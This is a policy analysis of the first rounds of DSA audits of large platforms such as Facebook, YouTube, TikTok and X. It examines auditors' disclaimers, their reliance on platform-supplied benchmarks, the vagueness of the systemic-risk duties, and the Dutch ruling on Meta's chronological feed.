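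Missing evidence is also a much better reason for withholding a positive conclusion than a negative one. Unseen evidence in the Commission's files could overturn a finding that a platform complied, but it is unlikely to undo a finding that the platform ignored hundreds of valid complaints. Missing evidence might still justify withholding a negative conclusion where the meaning of the duty is in dispute, as it may be for systemic risks, but it doesn't justify giving no conclusion on 14 duties. FTI, X's first auditor, showed that a firm could reach conclusions during an investigation.

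Two of the Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 concerned duties that auditors had skipped. One was about the reporting of illegal content, including child sexual abuse and terrorist material, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). EY had not assessed that duty for Facebook. The other was about access for researchers, who ended up with partial or unreliable data, as RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* explains. EY had not assessed that duty for Facebook, and KPMG had not assessed it for TikTok. Audits of these duties might have missed the same problems, but they would have given the public an assessment a year earlier.

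The practice continued in the second round. According to KPMG's summary of that round, Facebook and Instagram again received no overall opinion because so many investigations were under way. DSA Observatory points out that the gaps could last for years if auditors stay silent until any court appeals end. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

Some disclaimers had nothing to do with investigations, since KPMG counted seven services under investigation but nine with multiple disclaimers. At the fashion retailer Zalando, Deloitte gave no conclusion on duties it couldn't test. These included duties on out-of-court dispute bodies, because the Commission had not yet published a list of them. This kind of disclaimer is more informative than a positive conclusion on a duty that nobody has had occasion to perform.

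### Methods from financial audit

Most first-round auditors worked under the assurance standard ISAE 3000. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes the techniques this standard borrows from financial audit: inspecting records, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing managers, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the same result. These techniques suit a company's ledgers, where a check that works today will probably work next month. The paper argues that they suit recommendation systems badly, because platforms constantly retrain and adjust these systems.

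KPMG found that 79.5% of audit procedures involved examining actual cases or data, either alone or together with internal controls, so the auditors did more than check whether the right procedures existed on paper. But the source of those cases and data was a problem, because Zornetta found that most audits relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing. Few auditors systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the Commission's database of moderation decisions, although a mismatch would have been a useful warning.

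A platform's description of its own systems can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed by saying that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor could learn from TikTok's documentation that the explanation feature existed, but would have to create an account and use the feature to find out that it was misleading.

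Under its contract with Meta, EY will not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". EY's report on Facebook makes Meta responsible for interpreting the law and defining ambiguous terms, and the YouTube report does the same for Google. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report where EY substantively interpreted the DSA or called Meta's interpretation inadequate.

Accountants often leave legal questions to lawyers, so the clause may be routine. But it fits poorly with the Delegated Regulation, under which some duties are expected to need "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation" and a platform should not use a contract to limit an auditor's methods. Another concern is that the parties agreed on the exclusion before EY had examined any particular duty and found it unclear.

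In the YouTube report, EY says it looked at only some aspects of some of the platform's algorithmic systems, and it declines to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn, and he reads them as a surrender.

A more charitable reading is that EY may have treated algorithms as evidence about a duty rather than as the thing under audit. It took this approach to Google's internal controls, testing some of them but declining to give an opinion on whether they are effective, because its job was to judge compliance with the DSA. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's recommendation system and determined that the main parameters matched those that YouTube describes to users, which is a relevant check for a duty to disclose parameters.

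The charitable reading fails for the systemic risk duties, because Article 34(2) requires platforms to assess the design of their recommendation systems. An auditor can't judge that assessment well without forming its own view of what the design does. Holznagel found little independent analysis of this kind in EY's work on YouTube's risks, which consisted mostly of checks on documents and scoring procedures.

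EY explains the exclusion by saying that algorithms may not work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases, which would be a good reason to test them. The Delegated Regulation suggests several ways to do so, including simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. However, as Holznagel notes, it requires tests only where the auditor still has reasonable doubts after its other work. An auditor that does this other work less thoroughly is less likely to have doubts, and so less likely to have to run tests.

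Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several recommendation options to let users switch between them easily. EY concluded that Facebook's control was available and "directly and easily accessible". Campaign groups had complained that the related option to turn off profiling did not stay selected. To check this, an auditor could choose the feed without profiling, close the app, reopen it and see which feed appeared. EY's description doesn't show whether it ran this test.

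In May 2026 the Irish media regulator opened two investigations into possible manipulative design around this choice on Facebook and Instagram (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator has not found a breach, and Meta may have changed the design since EY's audit. Still, user complaints helped prompt the investigations, which suggests that any problem is visible from outside the company.

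EY's check on how YouTube identifies minors is even harder to assess. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube correctly distinguished minors from adults. Solarova and colleagues found no method or accuracy figures to support this.

Even a single accuracy figure would not have been enough. If one user in ten is a minor, a system that labels everyone an adult is right 90% of the time but protects no minors. A reader would need to know what share of minors the system mistakes for adults, and how the auditor established users' real ages.

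Holznagel also criticized the lack of large-scale testing, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content and recording what happened to them. An evaluation of NetzDG, Germany's earlier law on social networks, had already included such a test.

These criticisms rest on the public reports. Solarova and colleagues studied only four of them and three areas of the law, and they acknowledge that they could see what auditors reported but not everything the auditors did. They also favour a rival method, in which researchers simulate users and record how the platform responds. The Commission's copies may describe better tests, but the Delegated Regulation requires auditors to justify the size and method of their samples in the report, so readers should not have to guess how the sampling was done.

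### Inexperience and the limits of assurance

The auditors had little time to prepare. The Commission published the Delegated Regulation on 2 February 2024, and Google and EY signed their contract for YouTube on 20 February. Nearly six months of the nine-month audit period had already passed, so EY had to rely on records for those months. Its report is dated 27 September, about a month after the one-year limit. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, also cites the short preparation time and says auditors changed their approach as they went along.

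This is a good explanation for incomplete records and improvised tests, and it implies that later audits should improve. It does not explain the contract clause on legal interpretation or the refusal to give assurance on algorithms, which were choices about the scope of the work. It also does not explain why auditors continued to issue disclaimers during investigations in the second round.

A second defence is that assurance standards left the firms little room. Zornetta notes that reasonable assurance has rarely been applied to complex, qualitative systems. According to Terzis and colleagues, Booking.com said during the consultation on the Delegated Regulation that other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative or even yes-or-no matters. Accountants also need suitable criteria to judge against, and the systemic risk duties may not provide them.

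The high standard may even have made the audits shallower. An auditor that must give a conclusion with high confidence has a reason to replace a difficult question, such as whether a platform reduced its risks to teenagers, with an easier one, such as whether it held a meeting about those risks and kept minutes. This defence is persuasive for the risk duties, but much less so for Facebook's feed control, which EY could have tested with a phone.

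### What precise duties would leave unchanged

If lawmakers rewrote every duty to be as definite as a deadline, the clause on legal interpretation would matter little, because little would be left to interpret. Auditors would also have less reason to fear that the Commission would contradict them, although it could still disagree with them about the facts.

Clearer duties would probably not end disclaimers during investigations, because auditors could still argue that they lacked evidence held in the Commission's files. In the first round, auditors already skipped three of the DSA's more definite duties. EY skipped Facebook's duties to tell people what it had decided about their reports and to send decisions to the Commission's database, and KPMG skipped TikTok's advertising archive.

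More precise duties would make algorithms easier to test, but auditors would probably still rely on the platform's own evidence. A rule that a user's choice of feed must stay in place for a year would help only if the auditor went back to check. If the law capped the share of minors that a platform could mistake for adults, an auditor could accept the platform's own measurement of that share.

Even with clearer duties, the platform would still choose and pay its auditor. Clearer duties would make a lenient conclusion easier for outsiders to spot, and so riskier for the auditor's reputation, but only where outsiders had enough evidence to check it.

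## What in the risk duties could leave auditors without a standard?

Auditors might have struggled with the systemic risk duties even if they had no client to please. Articles 34 and 35 set out in some detail what a platform must consider, but they don't specify how well it must do so or how much risk may remain afterwards. On this second explanation, the first reports were uninformative about risks to society because auditors had no definite standard to audit against.

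### The wording of the duties

Article 34(1) of the DSA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires a platform to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The assessment must cover four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
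- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being

Article 34(2) requires the platform to consider how five factors influence these risks: its algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and use of data. The platform must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages.

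Article 35(1) requires platforms to take measures against the risks they have found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, from redesigning the service to verifying users' ages, but introduces the list with "may include, where applicable", so no single measure is compulsory.

Many of the key terms have no pass mark.

| Provision | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 34(1) | "diligently" | How much work is enough |
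| Article 34(1) | "systemic risks" | When a problem is big enough to be systemic |
| Article 34(1) | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" | What to compare the effect with, and how likely it has to be |
| Article 34(1) | "severity and probability" | How to weigh a rare, grave harm against a common, mild one |
| Article 34(1) | "critical impact" | How much a new feature must change a risk before it needs its own assessment |
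| Article 34(2) | "whether and how" the factors influence the risks | How strong the evidence of a causal link must be |
| Article 35(1) | "reasonable, proportionate and effective" | How much risk may remain, and what cost to users' rights is acceptable |
| Article 35(1) | "tailored" to the specific risks | How closely a measure must fit a risk |

The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, help a little. In the text published by the Council of the EU, recital 79 suggests judging severity by how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to reverse, but it doesn't say how much weight to give each factor. Recital 86 adds that measures should be proportionate to the company's economic capacity. Recital 87 comes closest to a numerical standard, mentioning a 2016 code of conduct under which platforms process valid notices of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours.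 That figure covers only how quickly platforms process notices about one kind of content, and the recital adds that other kinds may need more or less time.

A case from before the DSA shows how hard "critical impact" is to apply. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes how Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and then gave a reaction five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it. Under the DSA, a company would have to decide before launch whether such a change was likely to have a critical impact, and whether the relevant "functionality" was the row of icons, which looks harmless, or the weight in the ranking formula.

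### Why an auditor needs suitable criteria

According to ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, suitable audit criteria under the IAASB's framework must be relevant to the decisions of the report's users and must not omit factors that could affect the conclusion. They must also be reliable, meaning that similarly qualified practitioners can use them to evaluate the same thing reasonably consistently.

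The risk duties do worst on reliability, which requires different auditors to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Two auditors who receive the same 1,000 complaint records and a limit of 72 hours for handling each complaint will count the same number of late cases. But if they have to decide whether a measure that cut views of illegal listings by 30% was "effective", and one accepts any real reduction while the other expects at least half, they will reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

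A larger sample reduces uncertainty about the facts, but not about what the law requires. Suppose an auditor is 99% sure of the facts but only 60% sure that the Commission and the courts would share its reading of "effective". If the other reading would reverse the result, the auditor's conclusion has about a 60% chance of being right however many records it inspects, which is well short of reasonable assurance.

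Because the duties were new, the European Commission included specific questions for auditing them in its Delegated Regulation. An auditor must analyse whether the platform identified its risks "appropriately", whether it "correctly" identified the features that needed an assessment before launch, and whether its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The analysis of the measures includes comparing how the platform addressed the risks before and after introducing them. But the regulation gives no standard for judging what is appropriate or correct, and it refers auditors to the platform's own benchmarks for the audit criteria.

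It also refers them to guidelines from the Commission and to the yearly reports of the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators. Article 35(2) requires those reports to include best practices for reducing systemic risks. Yet in its second report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) declined to call any measure a "best" or even a "good" practice, and warned against treating anything in the report as guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. It promised that future editions would aim to identify best practices.

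The Board compiled that report partly from the platforms' risk assessments and the published audits, so an auditor who turns to it for a standard will largely find a summary of what platforms and other auditors have already written. Auditors in the first round had no such report, because the Board didn't publish its first one until November 2025.

### Civic discourse as a test case

The law doesn't define civic discourse, which is roughly the public discussion of matters that concern a whole society. Recital 82, the only recital that explains this group of risks, is a single sentence that largely repeats the wording of Article 34.

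Suppose a video platform starts recommending more political videos. Over the following months, the share of users who watch any political news in a given week rises from 20% to 30%, and the share of abusive comments under political videos rises from 4% to 6%.

An auditor can check a lot here. It can see whether the platform wrote the risk down, considered its recommendation system, and looked at countries with small languages. It can draw its own sample of comments to test the 6% figure. If the platform ran a trial in which only half of users got the new recommendations, the auditor can examine whether the trial shows that the change caused both increases. Some of this takes skill and judgement, but two competent auditors would mostly agree.

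Two auditors may disagree about whether civic discourse got worse. One finds a negative effect because of the abuse, while the other thinks a large rise in the number of people following politics outweighs somewhat ruder comments. More data won't settle this, because the auditors have different ideas of what a healthy public debate looks like.

The platform's countermeasure raises the same problem. Suppose 60,000 of a million comments are abusive, and the platform introduces a filter that removes half of the abusive comments and 2% of the others. The filter removes 30,000 abusive comments and 18,800 legitimate ones. Article 35(1) requires the platform to consider the effect on fundamental rights, so the auditor has to decide whether losing about five legitimate comments for every eight abusive ones is proportionate. The Board also warned in its first report, quoted by Scott (2025) in *Assessing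 What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, that over-moderation "may negatively affect civic discourse", so the filter could add to the risk it is meant to reduce.

The Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks recommend measures for platforms to take around a vote, and an auditor can check whether a platform took them. But the guidelines don't set a tolerable level of harm, and much public debate happens outside election campaigns.

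### The retreat to procedure

In the first round, auditors mostly answered the questions that had clear answers. The DSA Observatory reviewed the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 in all 19 reports and found that auditors had largely limited themselves to procedural checks. They checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a stated measure, and had policies that broadly matched the formal requirements. In *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, Broughton Micova (2024) examined what the reports revealed about terrorist content and similarly concluded that, on the risk duties, auditors were checking that processes and policies existed.

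The clearest example is "critical impact", the test for whether a new feature needs its own risk assessment. KPMG advised AliExpress, Deloitte advised Booking.com and EY advised Google Search to adopt clearer internal policies on when a feature needs one. The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to assess something else, which is whether the platform correctly identified such features. To assess that, an auditor would have had to name a feature that the platform launched without an assessment and argue that its impact was likely to be critical.

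Three firms avoided the same question in the same way, which suggests that the wording of the duty was at least part of the problem. But all three belong to the European Contact Group and may have chosen a cautious approach together, which makes the evidence weaker.

An auditor could have found at least one feature to discuss, the TikTok Lite rewards programme. TikTok Lite is a version of the TikTok app, and the programme gave users points for watching videos. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok launching the programme without first assessing its risks, and TikTok withdrew it from the EU. But the case ended in a settlement, so there was no ruling on what "critical impact" means.

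FTI's audit of X was tougher, but most of its objections were also procedural. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it.

FTI went further in criticizing how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline content online but limits how widely it spreads. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI expected it to also consider that leaving the content up might add to the risk. An auditor can make this kind of criticism without a threshold for acceptable risk, because an assessment that examines only one side of a trade-off is poor wherever the threshold is set.

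X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing, among other reasons, the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the duties cover and how to interpret them. X thus used the vagueness of the duties as a reason to dismiss a critical finding, and other auditors had used it as a reason not to make one.

The platforms' own assessments did little to supply a standard. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, by the civil society organisation ECNL, covers three rounds of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that the platforms did not explain what level of risk they considered acceptable. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing how it arrived at that rating. X sorts its risks into three tiers but doesn't disclose the criteria for each. ECNL worked from the public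 versions, so the auditors may have seen more.

The assessments are also hard to compare. Broughton Micova notes that Google worked from 40 risk statements while Amazon used four broad categories. An auditor who wanted to judge one platform's diligence against another's would first have had to match up their lists.

### What auditors asked for in advance

Mazars (2023), as Forvis Mazars was then called, raised the problem more than a year before the first reports. In its response to the draft Delegated Regulation, it asked for common criteria set by the Commission or an independent body. It argued that auditors should not be responsible for defining criteria, including the materiality threshold, the point at which a platform's errors become large enough to change a conclusion. Until common criteria existed, auditors would have to use each platform's own.

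Mazars also proposed that auditors give only limited assurance in 2024 and move to reasonable assurance in 2025, by which time they and the platforms should have a common understanding of the criteria. The Commission required reasonable assurance from the beginning.

An audit firm has an interest in asking someone else to set the criteria, since applying them is safer than defending its own. But Mazars made the request before anyone had criticised a DSA audit, so it can't have been an excuse after the fact. Verfassungsblog similarly argued that more specific rules would increase legal certainty and keep auditors from gaining too much power.

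A first phase at limited assurance would probably have achieved less than Mazars hoped. Auditors would have had to collect less evidence, but they would still have needed to know what "effective" means. The common understanding Mazars expected by 2025 did not exist by July 2026, when the Board was still unwilling to name a good practice.

### Are open terms a good excuse?

Holznagel regards interpreting the DSA as part of the auditor's job, and the Delegated Regulation supports this view. It gives a worked example for Article 28(1), which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors. The auditor should learn how minors use the service and what risks they face, then check whether the platform has tools to establish users' ages, whether those tools work, and whether it has appropriate ways of detecting people who seek to harm minors. None of these steps needs a number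 fixed in advance, and an auditor could break down the duties in Articles 34 and 35 in much the same way.

A vague term can still clearly apply to some cases. The law sets no maximum share of illegal listings, but the Commission still fined AliExpress under the risk duties. No plausible reading of "diligently" or "effective" would excuse faults such as AliExpress's uninformative measure of moderation. Open wording therefore gives auditors good reason to hesitate over borderline cases such as the comment filter, but it doesn't justify silence about plain failures.

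Holznagel's argument is limited, however, because an auditor's interpretation isn't binding. If each firm develops its own interpretation, readers can't tell whether two platforms received different conclusions because they behaved differently or because their auditors read the law differently.

Financial auditors also work with open terms when they give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a "true and fair view" and consider whether the company can stay in business. These terms are no more precise than "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but auditors can interpret them using detailed accounting rules and decades of court judgments and disciplinary cases. Two auditors who disagree about how to record a lease can look up the rule. By contrast, when auditors wrote their first DSA reports in 2024, the Commission had not yet found any platform in breach of Article 34 or 35.

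The comparison supports the auditors for the first round, but it also suggests the problem could shrink, because open-ended standards become more definite as people apply them to particular facts, give reasons and face challenges. An audit report that explained why a measure was or wasn't effective would contribute to that process even if the Commission later disagreed, while a report that only confirms that a policy exists contributes very little.

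Lawmakers also had reasons to keep the duties open. The Board argues that the framework lets regulators identify harmful features flexibly and keep up with new technology. A fixed list of risks from 2022 might well have missed those that AI chatbots pose to children, which are now among the Board's concerns.

### Proposals for making the duties auditable

In *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, published by the Berlin think tank interface, then called SNV, Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) recommended that auditors describe risks in a standard form, so that readers could compare audits. They were critical of the more obvious remedy, using metrics to assess the probability and severity of each risk, and wanted the Commission to acknowledge the problems with such metrics.

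Figures ECNL collected show how a metric can mislead. In the first half of 2025, TikTok reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. In the same period, it restored about 43% of the content whose removal users had appealed. Both figures could be correct, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But an auditor who set the pass mark at 95% would pass TikTok on the first measure and fail it badly on the second.

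X's figure is weaker still. X claimed that the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach were roughly 99% accurate, because only 1% of appeals against them succeeded. But users had appealed against only about 2% of the labels, so the figure is little evidence of how accurate the rest were.

**Risk scenarios.** Meßmer and Degeling had already worked out an alternative to such metrics. The auditor first studies the platform and decides whom to involve, such as developers, researchers and people affected by the risk. It then turns an abstract risk into a specific scenario. For mental well-being, the scenario might be that a social media feed shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much content about self-harm. The auditor then chooses a way to measure this and reports the results in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

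An audit can be informative even where the duty sets no threshold for compliance. An auditor could set up test accounts that behave like the user in this scenario and count what the feed recommends. If 12% of the recommended videos concern self-harm on one platform and 3% on another, the auditor may still not be able to say that either platform broke the law, because "excessive" has no threshold. But readers would learn how the two compare, and next year they could see whether the first had improved.

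Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors sample content for particular risks and analyse it under the law. Sampling before and after moderation shows both what people try to post and what users see. If 50 posts in a random sample of 10,000 are illegal after moderation, the auditor can estimate the overall rate at 0.5%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points. The method suits illegal content best, because other laws already define what is illegal. Sorting posts by whether they damage civic discourse would be much harder, and even for illegal content someone has to decide whether 0.5% is acceptable.

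*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision-tree toolkit for assessing risks to fundamental rights. The assessor answers questions about which part of the platform is involved, who is affected, which right is at stake and whether the interference is justified, then rates how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is. The toolkit also requires an explicit threshold for each category of risk.

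The toolkit's designers developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts and tried it on two invented user scenarios, so its performance in a real audit is unknown. Two auditors using it might still choose different thresholds, but a reader could find the exact question on which they disagreed, which the first-round reports rarely allowed.

Broughton Micova wants regulators, researchers and companies to define what "good" looks like for each risk. For terrorist content, she proposes balancing targets for preventing exposure with targets for protecting fundamental rights. If the only target were for exposure, a platform could meet it by deleting far too much. For the comment filter, one target would limit the abuse that remains and the other would limit the legitimate comments lost.

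She also sees evidence that audits can change behaviour when expectations are explicit. After its first audit, LinkedIn promised to improve what it told users about their reports of content and to remove undue limits on complaints. The DSA spells out its duties on both points in more detail than the risk duties.

Someone with authority would still have to choose the targets. Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on measures against specific risks. The Commission already adopted guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 in July 2025, and according to the Board it now uses them as a benchmark when it supervises that duty. ECNL wants the Commission to set defined standards for risk assessments as well.

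Civic discourse would be the hardest subject for such guidelines. A limit on the number of abusive comments, or of legitimate comments lost to moderation, would amount to an official judgement about how people should argue over politics. The Commission would have to make that judgement while, as Scott notes, the US government is already comparing the DSA to censorship.

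## Who decides what counts as compliance?

Someone has to turn legal terms such as "frequently" or "without undue delay" into something an auditor can measure. In DSA audits the platform does this first, much as AI developers set their own capability thresholds. The Delegated Regulation then requires auditors to base the audit criteria on the platform's benchmark, which lets the auditor's client fill in what the law leaves open.

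### The benchmark rule

Article 10(2)(a) of the European Commission's regulation requires the auditor to define its criteria for each duty "on the basis of" the benchmarks and other information that the platform supplies under Article 5(1)(a). The auditor must also state its materiality threshold, or tolerance for error. Recitals 12 and 22 repeat that the benchmarks are the basis for the criteria.

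Under Recital 16, an auditor that finds a platform compliant by a benchmark but has remarks on the benchmark itself should give a conclusion of "positive with comments". The auditor can draw its remarks from Commission guidelines, enforcement decisions or court judgments, but the platform still gets a favourable grade.

Suppose a platform's benchmark for answering complaints is 72 hours and the auditor tolerates 5% late answers. Out of 1,000 complaints, the platform answered 970 within 72 hours, including 700 within 48. By the platform's benchmark, 3% were late, so it passes. An auditor who believes the law requires an answer within 48 hours would count 30% as late, but under recital 16 the conclusion would apparently still be "positive with comments".

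The rule can also penalise platforms for setting stricter targets. With the same 5% tolerance, a platform that promises an answer within 24 hours and manages it 90% of the time would fail, while one that promises seven days and always answers on the sixth would pass. A platform that expects an audit therefore has a reason to choose an easy benchmark, although it risks embarrassment when the report makes the benchmark public.

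### How the rule changed before adoption

The Commission's draft of May 2023 gave auditors more freedom. According to Deloitte's *Rules for external audit under the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the draft called for a "positive with comments" opinion when the auditor recommended improvements that did not affect its conclusion, or when it had applied criteria that differed from the platform's benchmarks. Under the draft, an auditor could therefore use its own criteria, and a platform could presumably fail by them.

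In the final text of October 2023, the Commission replaced the passage about different criteria with one about "remarks on the benchmarks". Deloitte concluded that this removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own, and added that many audit firms and platforms had recommended the change during the consultation.

Deloitte both advises and audits platforms, so it had an interest in the outcome, but other responses to the consultation support its account. Mazars also wanted someone other than the auditor to set the criteria. CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023), from a trade association for technology companies, argued that auditors should neither define the criteria nor interpret the law. It proposed that early audits cover only "binary" duties, with the others added as regulators and courts clarified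 them.

CCIA Europe also worried that vague duties might make auditors so cautious that a positive conclusion would be "close to impossible". The Commission kept those duties in the audits, but basing the criteria on the platforms' benchmarks made that problem much less likely.

According to the European Commission's memorandum, the audit firms said it would be difficult to set criteria independently if neither the platforms nor a third party supplied benchmarks. They feared that results would be hard to compare and that their independence might suffer. An auditor that writes the criteria is in effect telling its client how to comply, and then has to judge whether its own advice was good enough. This can compromise its independence, although a standard written by the client looks like a bigger threat.

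DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that large auditors also feared a race to the bottom, presumably one in which audit firms would offer lenient criteria to win clients. The final rule doesn't prevent this, since a platform can now choose a lenient benchmark itself.

Some respondents suggested that third parties could write the criteria, possibly as formal standards. The Commission thought it was too early to prescribe in detail how auditors should work, but left open the option of promoting voluntary standards later. The platforms' benchmarks were therefore the most readily available criteria for the 2024 audits. They were a reasonable stopgap, but the Commission set no date for replacing them.

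### Facebook's benchmarks

Under Article 20(4), a platform must deal with complaints about its moderation decisions in a timely manner and reverse wrong decisions without undue delay. Facebook defines both terms as 72 hours. An auditor can use the platform's time stamps to count the cases that took longer, but can't tell from them whether three days is soon enough for an election candidate whose post Facebook wrongly removed two days before the vote.

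The 72 hours may well be reasonable for most complaints, but EY didn't say whether it thought so, or why.

Article 22(1) also requires platforms to handle reports from trusted flaggers "without undue delay". Holznagel points out that Facebook had set no number for this duty. Facebook's choices therefore made the same phrase measurable for only one of the two duties.

Facebook's benchmark for repeat offenders is easier to dispute. Article 23(1) requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Facebook starts blocking users at seven infringements in one year, with a 24-hour block limited to a particular territory. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to infringers. A user who commits six infringements in every twelve-month period would never reach the threshold.

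Suppose an auditor samples 200 users who reached seven infringements and finds that Facebook blocked every one of them for 24 hours. This is good evidence that Facebook follows its own rule, but no evidence that seven is the right reading of "frequently" or that 24 hours is a "reasonable period". The sample also leaves out users with five or six infringements, whom Facebook might be wrong to leave alone.

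Article 23(3) of the DSA requires a platform deciding on a suspension to consider how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts were illegal, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. An auditor could therefore have asked how a platform with a threshold of seven considers the other three factors.

Some benchmarks don't even include anything an auditor can count, so a platform can hardly fail them. Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their terms and conditions proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. Broughton Micova found that Meta's and Google's benchmarks for this duty consisted of intentions and definitions, with no specific targets.

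The last section's test of suitable criteria helps explain both the appeal of benchmarks and their weakness. A number such as 72 hours makes the criteria reliable, but criteria must also be relevant to the report's readers, most of whom want to know whether Facebook obeyed the law.

### The feed without profiling

Article 38 requires every recommendation system on a very large platform to have at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The usual example is a chronological feed. Campaign groups say this option did not stay selected on Facebook and Instagram.

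EY did not mention this as a problem. According to Holznagel, that was because EY had never worked out that Article 38 requires an effective choice. In the Facebook audit, EY usually copied the text of the law as its audit criterion and added Meta's definition of a term if there was one. Based on the text alone, a feed that disappears when the user closes the app could still count as an option.

EY did catch that Facebook Dating lacked an opt-out, which Meta acknowledged. An auditor can find a missing option by comparing the service with the text of the law, but it needs a view of what an option is for before it can object to one that keeps switching itself off.

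A Dutch court formed such a view in 2025. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta that September, and on 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had violated the DSA by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*).

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. A user has to deliberately select the feed without profiling, so the court did not accept that moving to another part of the app was a decision to go back to the profiled feed. It found that making people choose again each time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and is incompatible with the wording of Article 27(3), the duty to let users switch easily. It ordered Meta to preserve the choice for Dutch users and to make the option easier to reach in several places, including the Reels video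 sections of both services.

In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta no longer contested the breach in that appeal, but it still disagreed with the finding and planned to fight it in full proceedings (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The appeal judges also considered whether Instagram users would understand that a small "v" next to "For You" opens a menu with other feeds. They sided with Meta, finding it plausible that people recognise the symbol. The Dutch courts decided some points against Meta and others in its favour without using a numerical threshold. They considered what happens on the screen and what a user would understand by it, which an auditor can also do.

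The ruling doesn't prove that EY's conclusion was wrong. It is provisional and concerns the design in 2025, and the order covers only the Netherlands. Meta argues that the Commission and other European-level regulators should decide the question, not national courts. As of July 2026, according to Fabbri, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3).

### Must the auditor accept the benchmark?

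There are two main readings of the benchmark rule. On Deloitte's, the auditor has to use management's benchmarks and can only comment on them. Holznagel argues that the DSA itself is the criterion, so an auditor must judge whether a benchmark satisfies the law. The readings lead to different conclusions in some cases:

| Situation | If the benchmark binds the auditor | If the auditor must apply the DSA itself |
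|---|---|---|
| The platform meets a benchmark that satisfies the law | Positive | Positive |
| The platform meets a benchmark that is too weak for the law | Positive with comments | Negative |
| The platform misses a benchmark that is stricter than the law | Probably negative | Positive, perhaps with comments |
| The platform has no benchmark | Unclear | The auditor interprets the duty |

The drafting history supports Deloitte's reading. The Commission deleted the reference to different criteria after audit firms and platforms objected to setting their own, and recital 16 sets out what to do when an auditor has doubts. The words "on the basis of" in Article 10 also suggest a duty to do more than look at the benchmarks.

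Holznagel concedes that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it can only mean that the auditor should use compatible metrics. If a platform measures its response time in hours, for example, the auditor would do the same but decide for itself how many hours the law allows. His main argument is that Article 37 of the DSA requires the auditor to assess compliance with the law's obligations. The Delegated Regulation supplements the DSA, so it can't replace those obligations with the platform's version of them.

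The Delegated Regulation also supports his view. Under Article 8, even a "positive with comments" requires the auditor to conclude that the platform complied with the *obligation*, which the article doesn't equate with meeting the benchmark. Recital 16 adds that comments should not concern "the assessment of compliance itself". An auditor's objection that a benchmark is too weak to satisfy the law is about compliance, so it doesn't belong in a comment.

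The binding reading is weakest for the systemic risk duties. Suppose a platform defines a diligent risk assessment as one in which managers hold a yearly workshop and give every risk a score. An auditor can confirm that the workshop took place and that every risk has a score. But the auditor must also analyse whether the assessment was appropriate and the countermeasures effective, and can't determine either from the minutes of a workshop.

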